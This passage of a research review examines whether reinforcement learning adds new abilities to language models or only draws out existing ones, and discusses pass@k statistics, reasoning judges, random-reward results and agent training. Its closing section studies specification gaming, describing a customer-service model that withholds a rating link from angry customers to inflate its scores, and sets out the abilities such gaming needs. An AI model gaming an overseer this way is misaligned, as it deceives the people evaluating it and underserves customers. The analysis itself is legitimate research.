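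The base model reached some correct answers through invalid or incomplete reasoning. One AIME problem concerns every rhombus with its corners on a certain hyperbola and its centre at the origin. The base model wrongly treated the rhombus as a square and still reached the correct answer, 480. On a problem about a tetrahedron, it gave the correct answer, 104, without finishing its calculation. It may have memorized that answer from its pretraining data. Wen and colleagues consider the 2025 AIME a cleaner test because it appeared after the base model's training data ended.

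The trained model does not keep its lead on the other three test sets. On MATH500 and AMC23, another set of competition problems, the base model needed only a few attempts to solve the problems with sound reasoning, so the trained model could do little better. On Minerva, training brought no improvement. The finding therefore rests on one pair of models and two sets of 30 problems.

### How well the judge checks reasoning

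There were too many solutions to check by hand, so Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter language model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They instructed it to look for mistakes in calculation, logic and concepts, and for missing steps. It checked each solution three times, and the researchers counted approvals in three ways, requiring approval in at least one check, in a majority, or in all three.

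Requiring three approvals helps most when the judge's mistakes are independent. If the judge wrongly approved a flawed solution 30% of the time, three independent judgments would all approve it only 2.7% of the time. But a model that overlooks a mistake once is likely to overlook it again.

A large k also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a base model reaches the right answer to a problem 20 times, always through bad reasoning, and the judge wrongly approves each solution 10% of the time. There is then an 88% chance that the judge approves at least one, which is enough for the problem to count as solved. Wrong approvals would help the base model catch up, so they cannot explain why it stayed behind. Wrong rejections could, especially on problems where the base model had only one or two sound solutions.

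Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, directly tested the judge that Wen and colleagues had used, along with two others. They started with 720 solutions that had correct answers, written by two newer Qwen models. They damaged copies of these in four ways and asked all three judges to assess every version.

| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash approves | Qwen3.6 approves | Original judge approves |
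|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number in the middle changed | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning removed | about 85% | about 92% | about 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Correct answer replaced by the same wrong number throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

The second and third rows matter most because the judge in CoT-Pass@K only receives solutions whose final answer is right. All three judges approved the damaged reasoning almost as often as the original. The two larger judges also approved a wrong answer more often when the reasoning contained the same wrong number, which suggests they mainly checked whether the reasoning and the answer agreed.

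A single wrong number in a long solution is a much smaller error than treating every rhombus as a square, and Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether each changed number affected later steps. A judge could miss small errors and still catch the base model's worst mistakes. Indeed, the Qwen3.6 judge approved only 62% of the correct answers from older Qwen2.5 models, compared with 95% from newer models. It is still unclear what the original judge responds to. It may approve solutions more often when they look complete, and if models trained by reinforcement learning write more such solutions, the comparison would favor those models.

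The correction also makes much less difference for newer models. With 64 attempts per problem, ordinary pass@k exceeded CoT-Pass@k by an average of 19.7 percentage points for the older models and 4.1 for the newer ones. Taşaltı and colleagues did not repeat the comparison between a base model and its trained version, so their audit weakens the evidence for the trained model's lead but does not show that the lead is false.

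Yue and colleagues' hand checks and code results suggest that guessing explains only part of the base models' success. Guessing rarely works in code, yet base models catch up with trained models there too. Code results also differ between studies, however. Wen and colleagues cite results from AceReason-Nemotron's developers, whose trained model kept a lead on LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of programming problems.

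### Whether rewarding answers improves reasoning

Wen and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that GRPO should improve reasoning even though it rewards only final answers. Let s be the share of solutions with sound reasoning, a the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, and b the chance that flawed reasoning does. If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, then in large groups the average advantages are

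sound reasoning: (1 − s)(a − b)/σ

flawed reasoning: −s(a − b)/σ

Suppose 20% of sampled solutions are sound, and that sound solutions reach the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 10% of the time. Sound solutions then have an average advantage of about 1.5 and flawed ones about −0.4. Training therefore favors sound reasoning whenever it is more likely to give the right answer. But a flawed solution that reaches the right answer gets the same reward as a sound one, and on some problems a bad shortcut may work as often as proper reasoning. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training could then reinforce the shortcut.

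Reasoning improved slowly in their own training run. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but the judge still found flawed reasoning in a substantial share of those correct answers.

An experiment from April 2026 shows that training can raise accuracy without making the written reasoning more useful. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured two things:

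- To see whether the answer depended on the reasoning, they cut the reasoning off at different points, made the model answer at once, and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed.
- To see whether the reasoning was complete enough to follow, they removed the stated answer and asked another model to work it out, with and without the original question. If the reasoning is sufficient, the two results should agree.

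The first measure fell during training on 19 of the 40 puzzles, and the second fell on 17. On puzzles where both ended up low, models trained to answer without reasoning did about as well as the reasoning models. On the other puzzles, the reasoning models were about 18 points more accurate. In one task that involves rearranging a grid of numbers, the trained model's accuracy rose while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

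Neither measure tests whether each step is logically correct, and the experiment used small models that had already been instruction-tuned. Still, it shows a problem with any score based on reading the reasoning. A model may reach an answer by a reliable method that it does not write down, so flawed or incomplete reasoning does not prove that it guessed. A sound written solution also does not prove that the model used it to reach the answer.

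### What zero successes can show

A model that never solves a problem in 128 attempts may still be able to solve it. If its chance of success on each independent attempt is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with n failures, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The 95% upper bound is 2.3% after 128 failures and 0.29% after 1,024.

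A test of 128 attempts can easily miss a success rate of 1%, because a model with that rate fails all of them about 28% of the time. If reinforcement learning samples answers in groups of 16, about one group in seven would still contain a correct answer. Training could then improve an existing ability that the test had recorded as absent.

The bound does let researchers estimate the minimum improvement. If the trained model solves the problem 90% of the time and the model failed all 128 attempts before training, its success rate probably rose at least 39-fold. With 1,024 failures, it probably rose at least 300-fold. Researchers can defend an estimate like this, but they can't defend the claim that the ability was completely absent before training.

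Results from similar problems can be combined, as with the starting model's 12,800 failures on the robot-factory puzzles in *RL Grokking Recipe*. Those failures are good evidence about the puzzle family as a whole, but the model could still have had a 2% chance of solving one particular puzzle.

Comparing models only on problems that the base model failed creates another error. If the base model has a 1% chance of solving each of 500 problems on any attempt, it will fail to solve about 138 of them in 128 attempts each. An identical copy of the model, tested separately, will solve about 100 of those 138, which would look like 100 new abilities. The copy will also fail on about 100 problems that the original solved, so a comparison needs to count losses as well as gains.

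### Twenty problems against nineteen

If a base model solves 20 of 30 problems within its sampling budget and the trained model solves 19, that result gives almost no evidence about whether training added abilities.

First, the totals don't show which problems each model solved. The trained model's 19 may all be among the base model's 20, in which case training added no solved problems and lost one. But the totals would be the same if both models solved 9 problems, the base model alone solved another 11, and the trained model alone solved another 10. Training would then have brought 10 problems within the budget.

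Second, a lead of one problem is no better evidence than a coin toss. Only problems that exactly one of the models solves affect which model leads, and with totals of 20 and 19 the number of these must be odd, so they can't produce a tie. If either model were equally likely to be the one that solved each of them, the base model would come out ahead exactly half the time.

Even a larger lead on 30 problems can be weak evidence. In Yue and colleagues' AIME comparison, the base model solved four problems that the trained model missed, and the trained model solved none that the base model missed. If each of those four problems were equally likely to favor either model, all four would favor the same one 12.5% of the time. Meeting the usual 5% standard would take at least six problems favoring one model and none favoring the other.

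The result also doesn't show that the models are equally good. If the base model solved three problems that the trained model missed, and the trained model solved two that the base model missed, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in coverage would run from 11 points in the trained model's favor to 18 points in the base model's. Detecting a true difference of about three points with 80% probability would take about 1,200 problems of this kind.

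Sampling more attempts per problem does not replace testing on more problems, and the attempts add noise. If a model has a one-in-1,024 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, there is a nearly 50% chance that only one of two 1,024-attempt runs will solve it. Rankings from small tests can also be unreliable. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) mentions a 36-sample evaluation whose ranking changed when the sample grew to 500.

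### When success becomes chance

With enough attempts, a model will produce correct answers that it cannot work out. Suppose a network has learned only arithmetic. Because softmax gives every token some probability, the network will very occasionally answer "duck" when asked for 2 + 2, and that answer would not come from the method it learned for arithmetic. In the same way, if anyone could sample a present-day model often enough, it would eventually write out a proof from the distant future that it could not find by reasoning.

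On this argument, as k grows, a base model's successes come at first from unusual but coherent reasoning and then, at some much larger k, from chance. A base model that catches up with the trained model only by chance has not shown that it already had the trained model's ability.

The argument limits only what a success at very large k can prove about the base model. It does not show that reinforcement learning is confined to what that model can coherently work out. If the model succeeds by accident, training can reward that success, make it more common, and then build on it. After many such steps, a model may use methods that its pretrained version would hardly ever have produced.

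Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, show mathematically why large budgets say so little about skill. They define Cover@τ as the share of problems that a model solves with a probability of at least τ per attempt. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weights

k(1 − τ)^(k−1)

At k = 1, pass@k weights all values of τ equally. At k = 1,024, about 95% of the weight falls on values of τ below 0.29%, so the score mostly reflects whether a model can solve a problem at all and depends little on how reliably it does so. As k approaches infinity, the score approaches the share of problems the model has a nonzero chance of solving. Reporting Cover@τ for several values of τ would show how much of a model's coverage is reliable, but estimating it for very small τ still takes many attempts.

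Nobody has found a number of attempts, k, beyond which a correct answer reflects chance rather than skill, and the number probably varies by task. For problems with short answers, researchers could at least estimate the effect of guessing by grading a model's answers to one problem against the correct answer to another. If 1,024 attempts at one problem often include the other's answer, then 1,024 is too many attempts to show skill on that test.

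The right number of attempts to sample per problem, k, depends on the question. To test whether reinforcement learning could have discovered a solution by direct sampling, researchers should set k close to the number of attempts the model makes at each problem during training, which was about 26 for R1-Zero. To test whether repeated sampling could replace training, they should use as many attempts as they can feasibly generate and check. A company worried about rare failures in a product with millions of users may need a far larger k.

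### Prompts, formats and length limits

A test can also miss abilities that the base model has. Base models often continue a question instead of answering it, or put the answer where the grading program does not check. When Zhou and Li tested a base model on Countdown, fewer than 3% of its answers were in a valid format. Du and colleagues nearly matched the gains from reinforcement learning on GSM8K just by adding worked examples to the base model's prompt. In such cases, training may seem to have taught the model mathematics when it mostly taught it what kind of output to produce.

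Programs that check answers also make mistakes. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo et al., 2025) found seven kinds of error in commonly used checkers. Some reject "C" when the answer key has "C)1000", or reject 5, 3, 4 when the key has 3, 4, 5. Others read only the first number the model gives and ignore its later correction.

A more lenient checker can create the opposite problem by crediting a model with an answer it abandoned. Mayilvahanan and colleagues think a checker should accept a solution that gives the correct answer, 42, and later changes it to 84. But if a checker accepts any correct number in a solution, a model can make several guesses in one attempt.

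The limit on answer length can matter even more. Taşaltı and colleagues tested two small Qwen3.5 models on the 2026 AIME with a limit of 16,384 tokens. When they turned on the models' long reasoning mode, pass@64 fell from 91.7% to 40.0%, because most attempts reached the limit before giving a final answer. With the same models and problems, raising the limit to 65,536 tokens brought pass@64 up to 96.7%.

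The best sampling temperature depends on the model and the number of attempts, so using the same temperature for both models may favor one of them. A fairer method is to choose the best prompt and temperature for each model on a separate set of problems, then keep those settings for the test. Choosing them on the test problems would inflate the scores.

### What a model can practically reach

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose judging training by what it allows a model to do within practical limits. They define a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviors it can produce with a limited amount of sampling, search and further training. Training elicits a capability if it makes a behavior in this set more reliable, and creates one if it adds a behavior to the set.

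This means that the name of the training method does not settle the question. Reinforcement learning may only strengthen what the base model already does, while imitation can add something new if the examples come from a stronger model. Li and Liu distinguish four situations:

- The base model already produces the behavior regularly, and training makes it more consistent.
- The behavior is rare but turns up in repeated sampling, and training makes it common. This can raise scores greatly, so it is easy to mistake for a new capability.
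- The behavior lies behind a "barrier", meaning that it requires several unlikely steps, long-term planning or the use of tools. Ordinary sampling can't reliably reach it.
- The behavior is outside anything the base model can produce, so there is nothing for training to make more likely.

A rare behavior can take over suddenly because it overtakes a more common one once its reward advantage, relative to the penalty weight β, outweighs its lower starting probability.

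Li and Liu argue that training which stays close to the base model mainly elicits existing behavior. This rule is less reliable than their definition. Raising a behavior's probability from one in a million to 2% creates a KL divergence of only about 0.18 from the base model. Yet the behavior goes from very unlikely to almost certain to appear within a budget of 1,024 attempts, so under their definition this small change creates a capability.

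Li and Liu leave the practical limits open. They describe accessible support as a diagnostic idea with no single correct measure, so two researchers with different budgets can still disagree about whether the same behavior is new.

### Problems chosen because base models fail

*MATH-Beyond* turns this idea into a test. To leave trained models room to show improvement, Mayilvahanan and colleagues looked for problems that base models fail within 1,024 attempts:

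1. They started with 53,682 competition-style problems and removed those that would be hard to mark automatically, such as multiple-choice questions.
2. They removed problems that a distilled 7-billion-parameter model solved within 16 attempts, and took a random sample of the rest.
3. They kept problems on which at least one of two much stronger OpenAI models reproduced the listed answer, to show that the problem was solvable and the answer probably correct.
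4. They gave 21 smaller models 1,024 attempts at each of the remaining 184 problems.

These problems include 181 that at least one model failed to solve. All 11 models classed as base models, including two distilled ones, failed on the same 41. Those 41 are not especially hard for people. One is to count the triangles that have corners on a 26-by-26 grid of points and an area above 300, and GPT-5 rated its difficulty for humans at 1.5 out of 10.

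Mayilvahanan and colleagues report each trained model's "expansion rate", the share of problems that its starting model failed to solve but the trained model solves within 1,024 attempts. The rate was between 5% and 21% for four models trained by reinforcement learning, and 59% and 66% for two distilled models. Distillation also widened coverage more than reinforcement learning did in Yue and colleagues' experiments.

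The expansion rate leaves out losses, because a model cannot lose problems that its starting model never solved. But the losses follow from the number of problems that each model left unsolved:

| Trained model | Method | Solved by starting model | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 66 | 6 | 33 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | Reinforcement learning | 66 | 9 | 31 |
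| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | Reinforcement learning | 66 | 11 | 38 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | Reinforcement learning | 82 | 21 | 25 |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 69 | 66 | 21 |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 65 | 77 | 13 |

All four models trained by reinforcement learning lost more problems than they gained, and the three smallest lost about half of what their starting model could solve. The second version of ProRL had an expansion rate of 10% but a large overall loss of coverage.

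Some of the gains may also be due to chance. If the starting model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would fail 1,024 times in a row about 36% of the time, and a second run of 1,024 attempts would then have a 64% chance of solving it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues advise researchers to test the base model again before training, but they do not subtract the problems a second run would have solved from their own expansion rates. The smaller set also needs cleaning, since one problem appears twice among the ten examples they print from it. The set has only 41 problems, so each duplicate shifts the score by more than two points.

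### What a fair test would report

A fair test would use problems that appeared after the base model's training data ended, or invented tasks that it cannot have seen. The researchers would use one batch of attempts to find problems that the base model fails, and a separate batch to measure how often it solves them. They would then report:

- The whole pass@k curve for both models. Zhou recommends reading the change in coverage at large k together with the change in single-attempt accuracy, because the two can move in opposite directions.
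- The number of problems gained and lost, next to the gains and losses between two runs of the untrained model.
- For each apparent gain, the number of failed attempts by the base model, the upper bound on its success rate, and how often the trained model succeeds.
- The prompt, temperature and length limit, the share of answers cut off by that limit, and the scores under both a strict and a more lenient checker.
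- If a model judges the reasoning, how often it approves solutions with deliberate errors. Taşaltı and colleagues also recommend giving the ordinary pass@k beside the judged score, with more than one length limit.

A strong result might be that the base model, with its best prompt and a generous length limit, failed all 2,048 attempts at each of 25 new problems, while the trained model solved 20 of them more than half the time. The base model's success rate on any one of those problems would probably be below 0.15%. This would show that training enabled the model to often solve problems that the base model could hardly ever solve, but it would not prove that the ability was absent before training.

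## Whether the small-model results hold for large-scale agent training

Most of the experiments so far used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, often from the Qwen family, and trained them briefly on mathematics or code. Commercial developers now work on a much larger scale. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes reinforcement learning on a model with about a trillion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for any one token. At each training step, the model made about 25,000 attempts at tasks such as writing software, totaling 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens. The entire 450-step run in which Yue and colleagues measured a decline in coverage used at most 3.8 billion tokens, since each step had 1,024 answers of up to 8,192 tokens.

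The best reason to expect the small-model results to carry over is that the algorithm has hardly changed. Xiaomi also used GRPO, with groups of 16 attempts, and discarded groups in which every attempt failed, so a model of any size still learns nothing from a task it never solves.

On the other hand, a larger model has more component skills and occasionally succeeds at harder tasks, so it can earn rewards on more tasks. Training on many kinds of tasks also creates more chances for a skill learned on one kind to help with another. Frontier models also train as agents, which act over many rounds with tools such as a search engine or a command line and see the result of each action, feedback that a model answering in one go doesn't get.

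### Gains from random rewards

The reliance on Qwen models is a problem separate from model size. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards therefore produced nearly three quarters of the gain, even though they carried no information about which answers were right.

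Shao and colleagues' explanation involves the clip in GRPO, which limits how far an update can move a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so the clip blocks decreases below 0.72 but never blocks an increase. A token with a probability of 0.01 can hit both limits, at 0.012 and 0.008. Random rewards push probabilities up and down about equally often, so blocking only the decreases for likely tokens favours whatever the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math often writes a computer program as part of its reasoning, without running it. The share of answers that did this rose from 65% to over 90% during training on uninformative rewards, and Shao and colleagues link this habit to the higher accuracy. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often gained nothing from such rewards.

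Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes two alternatives. The first is that the model had already seen the test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama 3.1 8B managed 3.8%. The gains also largely vanished on the 2025 AIME. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this idea, proposing that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. The second alternative is that strong models in general can gain from random rewards, since the clipping effect is too small to matter and some models outside the Qwen family also improve. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are.

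Part of the gain may come from a low starting score. *Exploration vs Exploitation* notes that Qwen-Math models are very sensitive to prompt format, and that leaving out the usual instruction to box the answer can change the starting score a lot. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results and found discrepancies. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the *Spurious Rewards* team, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training.

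Results depend on the model's earlier training as well as its family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that when two versions of OLMo 2 were trained on identical answers with identical random rewards, one changed more than the other. When the training questions were strings of random tokens, the outcome depended sharply on whether they came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

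Random rewards cannot teach a model which mathematics is correct, so this result is unusually direct evidence that training can bring out what a model already has. That also makes it risky to generalise from Qwen. If a base model has memorised some test answers, repeated sampling will find them, and its coverage will look like reasoning ability. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, every model with a clear net loss of coverage is derived from Qwen.

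But not all the evidence depends on Qwen. Yue and colleagues also found crossing curves with Llama 3.1 8B. On the other side of the debate, Yuan and colleagues used Llama for their text functions, and Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a model from scratch for their letter grammar. We can therefore be fairly confident that both effects exist, but much less confident about how often each occurs in other model families.

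### Agents that search in several rounds

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested whether RL expands what a model can do when it has tools. They argue that an agent has two budgets, the number of attempts k and the number of rounds of tool use T within each attempt. To answer "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?", an agent that has to look up both facts cannot write the second search until the first has returned the director's name. More attempts with only one search each would not help, unless the agent guesses.

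Their measure, PASS@(k,T), is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most T rounds. They made 64 attempts at each question for each value of T. With T = 0 the agent has no tool, and the measure becomes ordinary pass@k.

Zhai and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is already instruction-tuned. They trained one copy with GRPO on 200 questions, rewarding only correct final answers, and a second copy to imitate one worked example for each of the same questions. The tool searched ten paragraphs per question, two of which contained the necessary facts. They then tested the models on 100 problems of each of three kinds, and counted a problem as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeded. Each attempt at a search question could take up to five rounds.

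| Test problems | Starting model | After imitation | After GRPO | Gained by GRPO | Lost by GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Two chained searches | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude from the last row that reinforcement learning expands what agents can do. But only six questions changed hands between the starting model and the GRPO model. If each were equally likely to go either way, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1, in either direction, would be

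2 × (6 + 1) / 2⁶ ≈ 0.22

A result like this would therefore occur more than one time in five even if there were no real difference. Pooling both kinds of search question gives 10 gains and 2 losses (p ≈ 0.04). That is suggestive, but a p-value this low is easy to get by choosing what to pool after seeing the results.

The GRPO model also led by 2 to 4 questions when the limit was one, two or three rounds. Those tests used fresh attempts, so this particular model probably has slightly wider coverage of these 100 questions. But a version saved 150 steps earlier solved only 78 of them, one more than the starting model. On the questions with two separate searches, the starting model did best with a limit of one round, where it solved 84. If each model used its best limit, the GRPO model's lead on those questions would fall from four to two.

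The contrast with imitation is stronger. Of the chained questions, the GRPO model solved nine that the imitation model missed, and the imitation model solved one that the GRPO model missed. The same calculation gives a p-value of 2 × (10 + 1) / 2¹⁰, or about 0.02. Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference to the learning signal, since both models trained on the same questions. However, the GRPO model generated 16,000 attempts over 55 hours of training, while the imitation model trained for about 12 minutes on 200 examples that followed a fixed template. Each search in those examples was the exact title of the right paragraph, which a model facing a new question may not know, so richer examples might have worked better.

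Even if the gain of four questions is real, Zhai and colleagues attribute it to a reweighting of strategies that the starting model already had. They split the GRPO model's successful attempts into search queries and reasoning, and measured the perplexity of each under the starting model. The queries had a perplexity of 2.07 and the reasoning 3.08, so the searches were close to what the starting model would have written, and the trained model differed more in how it used the results. On the five gained questions, the starting model usually found the right first paragraph but then repeated its first question, picked out the wrong name or wrote a second query that was too narrow. The trained model copied the right name into its next search.

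Reweighting can still widen coverage, as in the five-step task. But the experiment can't show expansion as the same paper formally defines it, because that definition requires problems that the starting model cannot solve in any number of attempts. After 64 failures, the chance of success on a single attempt could still be as high as 4.6%.

The run also poorly represents commercial agent training. On the chained questions, single-attempt accuracy fell from 36.3% to 33.5%, although GRPO rewards success on single attempts. Zhai and colleagues list as limitations that they used only one 7-billion-parameter model, one tool and a small collection of paragraphs.

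### Learning from nothing, as in Go

People who expect reinforcement learning to go far beyond pretraining often cite AlphaZero, a program by Google's DeepMind that reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi. It started by playing random moves against itself and never saw human games, so all its skill came from reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning can produce that much skill from random play, it is natural to expect at least as much when it starts with a model already trained on most of human writing.

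Yue and colleagues describe two differences between training language models and training AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. First, language offers far more possible actions than a board game. Second, training has to start from a pretrained model, because with so many possible actions, a model that began with random text would practically never earn a reward. They argue that pretraining helps by making sensible answers likely, but also limits what the model explores. The model mostly tries what pretraining made probable, and when it strays further, it usually produces nonsense that earns no reward.

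How often a beginner gets a useful reward matters more than the number of possible actions, since the number of possible Go games is also astronomically large. When two random players finish a game of Go, one of them wins, so even the first games help distinguish better play from worse. The program's opponent improves along with it, which keeps the games at the right difficulty. AlphaZero also used the rules of the game to search many moves ahead, then trained its network to choose the moves the search ranked highest. A model trying to prove a theorem usually has no opponent of equal strength, and a thousand failed proofs may all score zero.

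AlphaZero shows that reinforcement learning is not inherently limited to the abilities a system starts with. *RL Grokking Recipe* showed with its robot-factory puzzles that pretraining need not limit language models either. But AlphaZero's results can't predict what reinforcement learning will do for language models, because Go supplies useful rewards automatically, while most language tasks need someone to design the rewards.

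In Xiaomi's training, a second model grades attempts at coding tasks, giving more credit to better solutions among those that pass the tests. On some tasks with high pass rates, this provides a training signal even when all 16 attempts pass. Attempts that fail the tests still get no credit for partial progress, so the grader does not help with a coding task that the model being trained always fails.

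### Spending more on reinforcement learning

The small experiments may also have stopped too early. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, estimate that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the computation for its pretraining. They add that OpenAI used more than ten times as much computation on reinforcement learning for o3 as for its predecessor, o1, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4.

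To find out what more computation buys, Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours on training runs, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems. They fitted the results with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the average success rate on held-out problems after computation C, and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A model that starts at 30% with a ceiling of 61% and B = 1 reaches 45.5% at C_mid, about 51% at twice C_mid, and 58% at ten times C_mid.

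In their largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the results up to 100,000 followed the extrapolation closely. So at least one small model has had as many GPU-hours of reinforcement learning as R1-Zero, and its gains were levelling off predictably.

Changing the rule for updating the model raised the ceiling, as did using a larger model. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. A plateau in training is therefore weak evidence that a model has exhausted its pretrained abilities, because a technical fix may raise the plateau without any change to pretraining. But these curves track the average success rate over 16 attempts per problem, which rises whether training sharpens old abilities or adds new ones.

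The same limitation applies to the Xiaomi run, the most recent large one with published details. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger of two models and $0.9 million for the smaller. On DeepSWE, a test of long software-development tasks, the larger model's average score over three attempts rose from 58.4% to 72.6%, and the smaller one's from 48.7% to 65.7%. Xiaomi also ran a separate experiment on harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. It tested a model with three harnesses that the model had not trained with, and average success rose from about 50% to 66%, so at least some of what the model learned was not specific to its training harnesses.

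Only a test with many attempts per task could show whether the trained model solves tasks that its starting model could not. No laboratory appears to have published such a test comparing a frontier model with the model it started from. The closest is a preliminary test by outside researchers, Yue and colleagues, of Magistral Medium, which the French company Mistral had trained from its Mistral Medium 3 model by reinforcement learning alone. They reported that their sharpening result still held for this model, which is much more capable than those they had tested before but dates from mid-2025. DeepSeek has released both R1-Zero and its pretrained starting model, so researchers with enough hardware could run the same test on them.

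Cost does not explain the gap for a company that can afford the training. An attempt in Xiaomi's training used roughly 130,000 tokens, so making 256 attempts at each of 100 such tasks would take about 3.3 billion tokens, about as many as one training step used.

### Dividing the credit for frontier results

Frontier models improved greatly on hard mathematics and agent benchmarks in 2026, while their developers were using much more reinforcement learning. This does not prove that reinforcement learning creates new abilities, because developers also changed many other things between one model and the next, and they rarely publish scores from the stages in between.

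*MiMo-V2.6* describes these stages more openly than most papers do. Xiaomi pretrained the larger model on 30 trillion tokens. It then gave the model mid-training, a further round of prediction training, on data that included many realistic records of agents doing coding, research and other tasks. Xiaomi designed this stage to help the model find better ways of solving tasks later. A short stage of supervised fine-tuning followed, then reinforcement learning. The model already scored 58.4% on DeepSWE before reinforcement learning began. Someone who compared the finished model with an earlier generation would credit reinforcement learning with the effects of all these stages.

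Distillation also makes large-model results harder to interpret. In one experiment in *Magistral* (2025), Mistral first fine-tuned Mistral Medium 3 on about 1.3 million outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and then applied reinforcement learning on its hardest problems. Reinforcement learning added over 10 points on the 2025 AIME and 5 on LiveCodeBench, bringing the model level with DeepSeek-R1. This is a substantial gain for a large model, but the final score also depends on Mistral's pretraining and on all the training that went into DeepSeek-R1.

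How long a model works on each task also matters. In Xiaomi's run, scores generally rose as the model used more tokens. If a trained model writes twice as much per attempt, a fair comparison might give the starting model a higher length limit or two attempts instead of one. In mathematics, some test problems or close variants may have been in the training data. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, warn that benchmark gains can come from peculiarities of the training process rather than better reasoning, and that the cause is hard to establish because large models are opaque.

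Even with full disclosure, it might not be possible to divide the gains cleanly between training stages, because the stages depend on one another. Suppose reinforcement learning raises an old base model's score from 10% to 20% and a new one's from 20% to 70%. It adds 10 points in the first case and 50 in the second, so its contribution has no single correct value. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found this kind of dependence on pretraining data in small models they trained on word problems.

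A developer could measure how much the gains depend on the base model by applying the same reinforcement learning to two generations of base model, then sampling the two base models and the two trained models hundreds of times each on problems written after their training data ended. If the trained models reliably solved problems that their own base models never solved, those gains could be attributed to reinforcement learning, at least in combination with that pretraining. If the newer base model already solved the problems occasionally, making them solvable could be attributed mostly to the training before reinforcement learning.

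## What pretraining and reinforcement learning each add to gaming an overseer

Researchers can sample a base model to find out how often it solves a mathematics problem before reinforcement learning. Gaming an overseer is harder to measure this way because it combines several abilities with a tendency to use them. In one test from *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), a language model working in customer service has to end each conversation by sharing a link where the customer can rate it. If it leaves out the link more often for angry customers than for friendly ones, its ratings improve but its service does not.

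To do this deliberately, a model needs four things:

1. It has to know that overseers exist and how they judge, in this case through ratings.
2. It has to recognise when one is judging it. Here, that means noticing that this customer can rate this conversation.
3. It has to work out what would lead to a good judgement. Angry customers tend to give low ratings, so fewer of them should see the link.
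4. It has to be disposed to act on this, and to keep doing so over a long task.

A model can also game an overseer without any such reasoning. If leaving out the link earned higher rewards in training, reinforcement learning could train a model to do so habitually even if it has no concept of ratings. The evidence suggests that base models already have much of the knowledge needed for deliberate gaming, and some ability to recognise tests and reason about rewards. Reinforcement learning mainly makes models use these abilities more often, though their pretraining text also affects how often they do.

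### Knowing how overseers judge

Pretraining data include research papers, code and news articles about how developers train and test language models. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) filtered a large pretraining dataset for text about AI and flagged 9.3% of it. The filter was broad and also caught fiction about hostile machines, but a base model clearly has many chances to learn about overseers.

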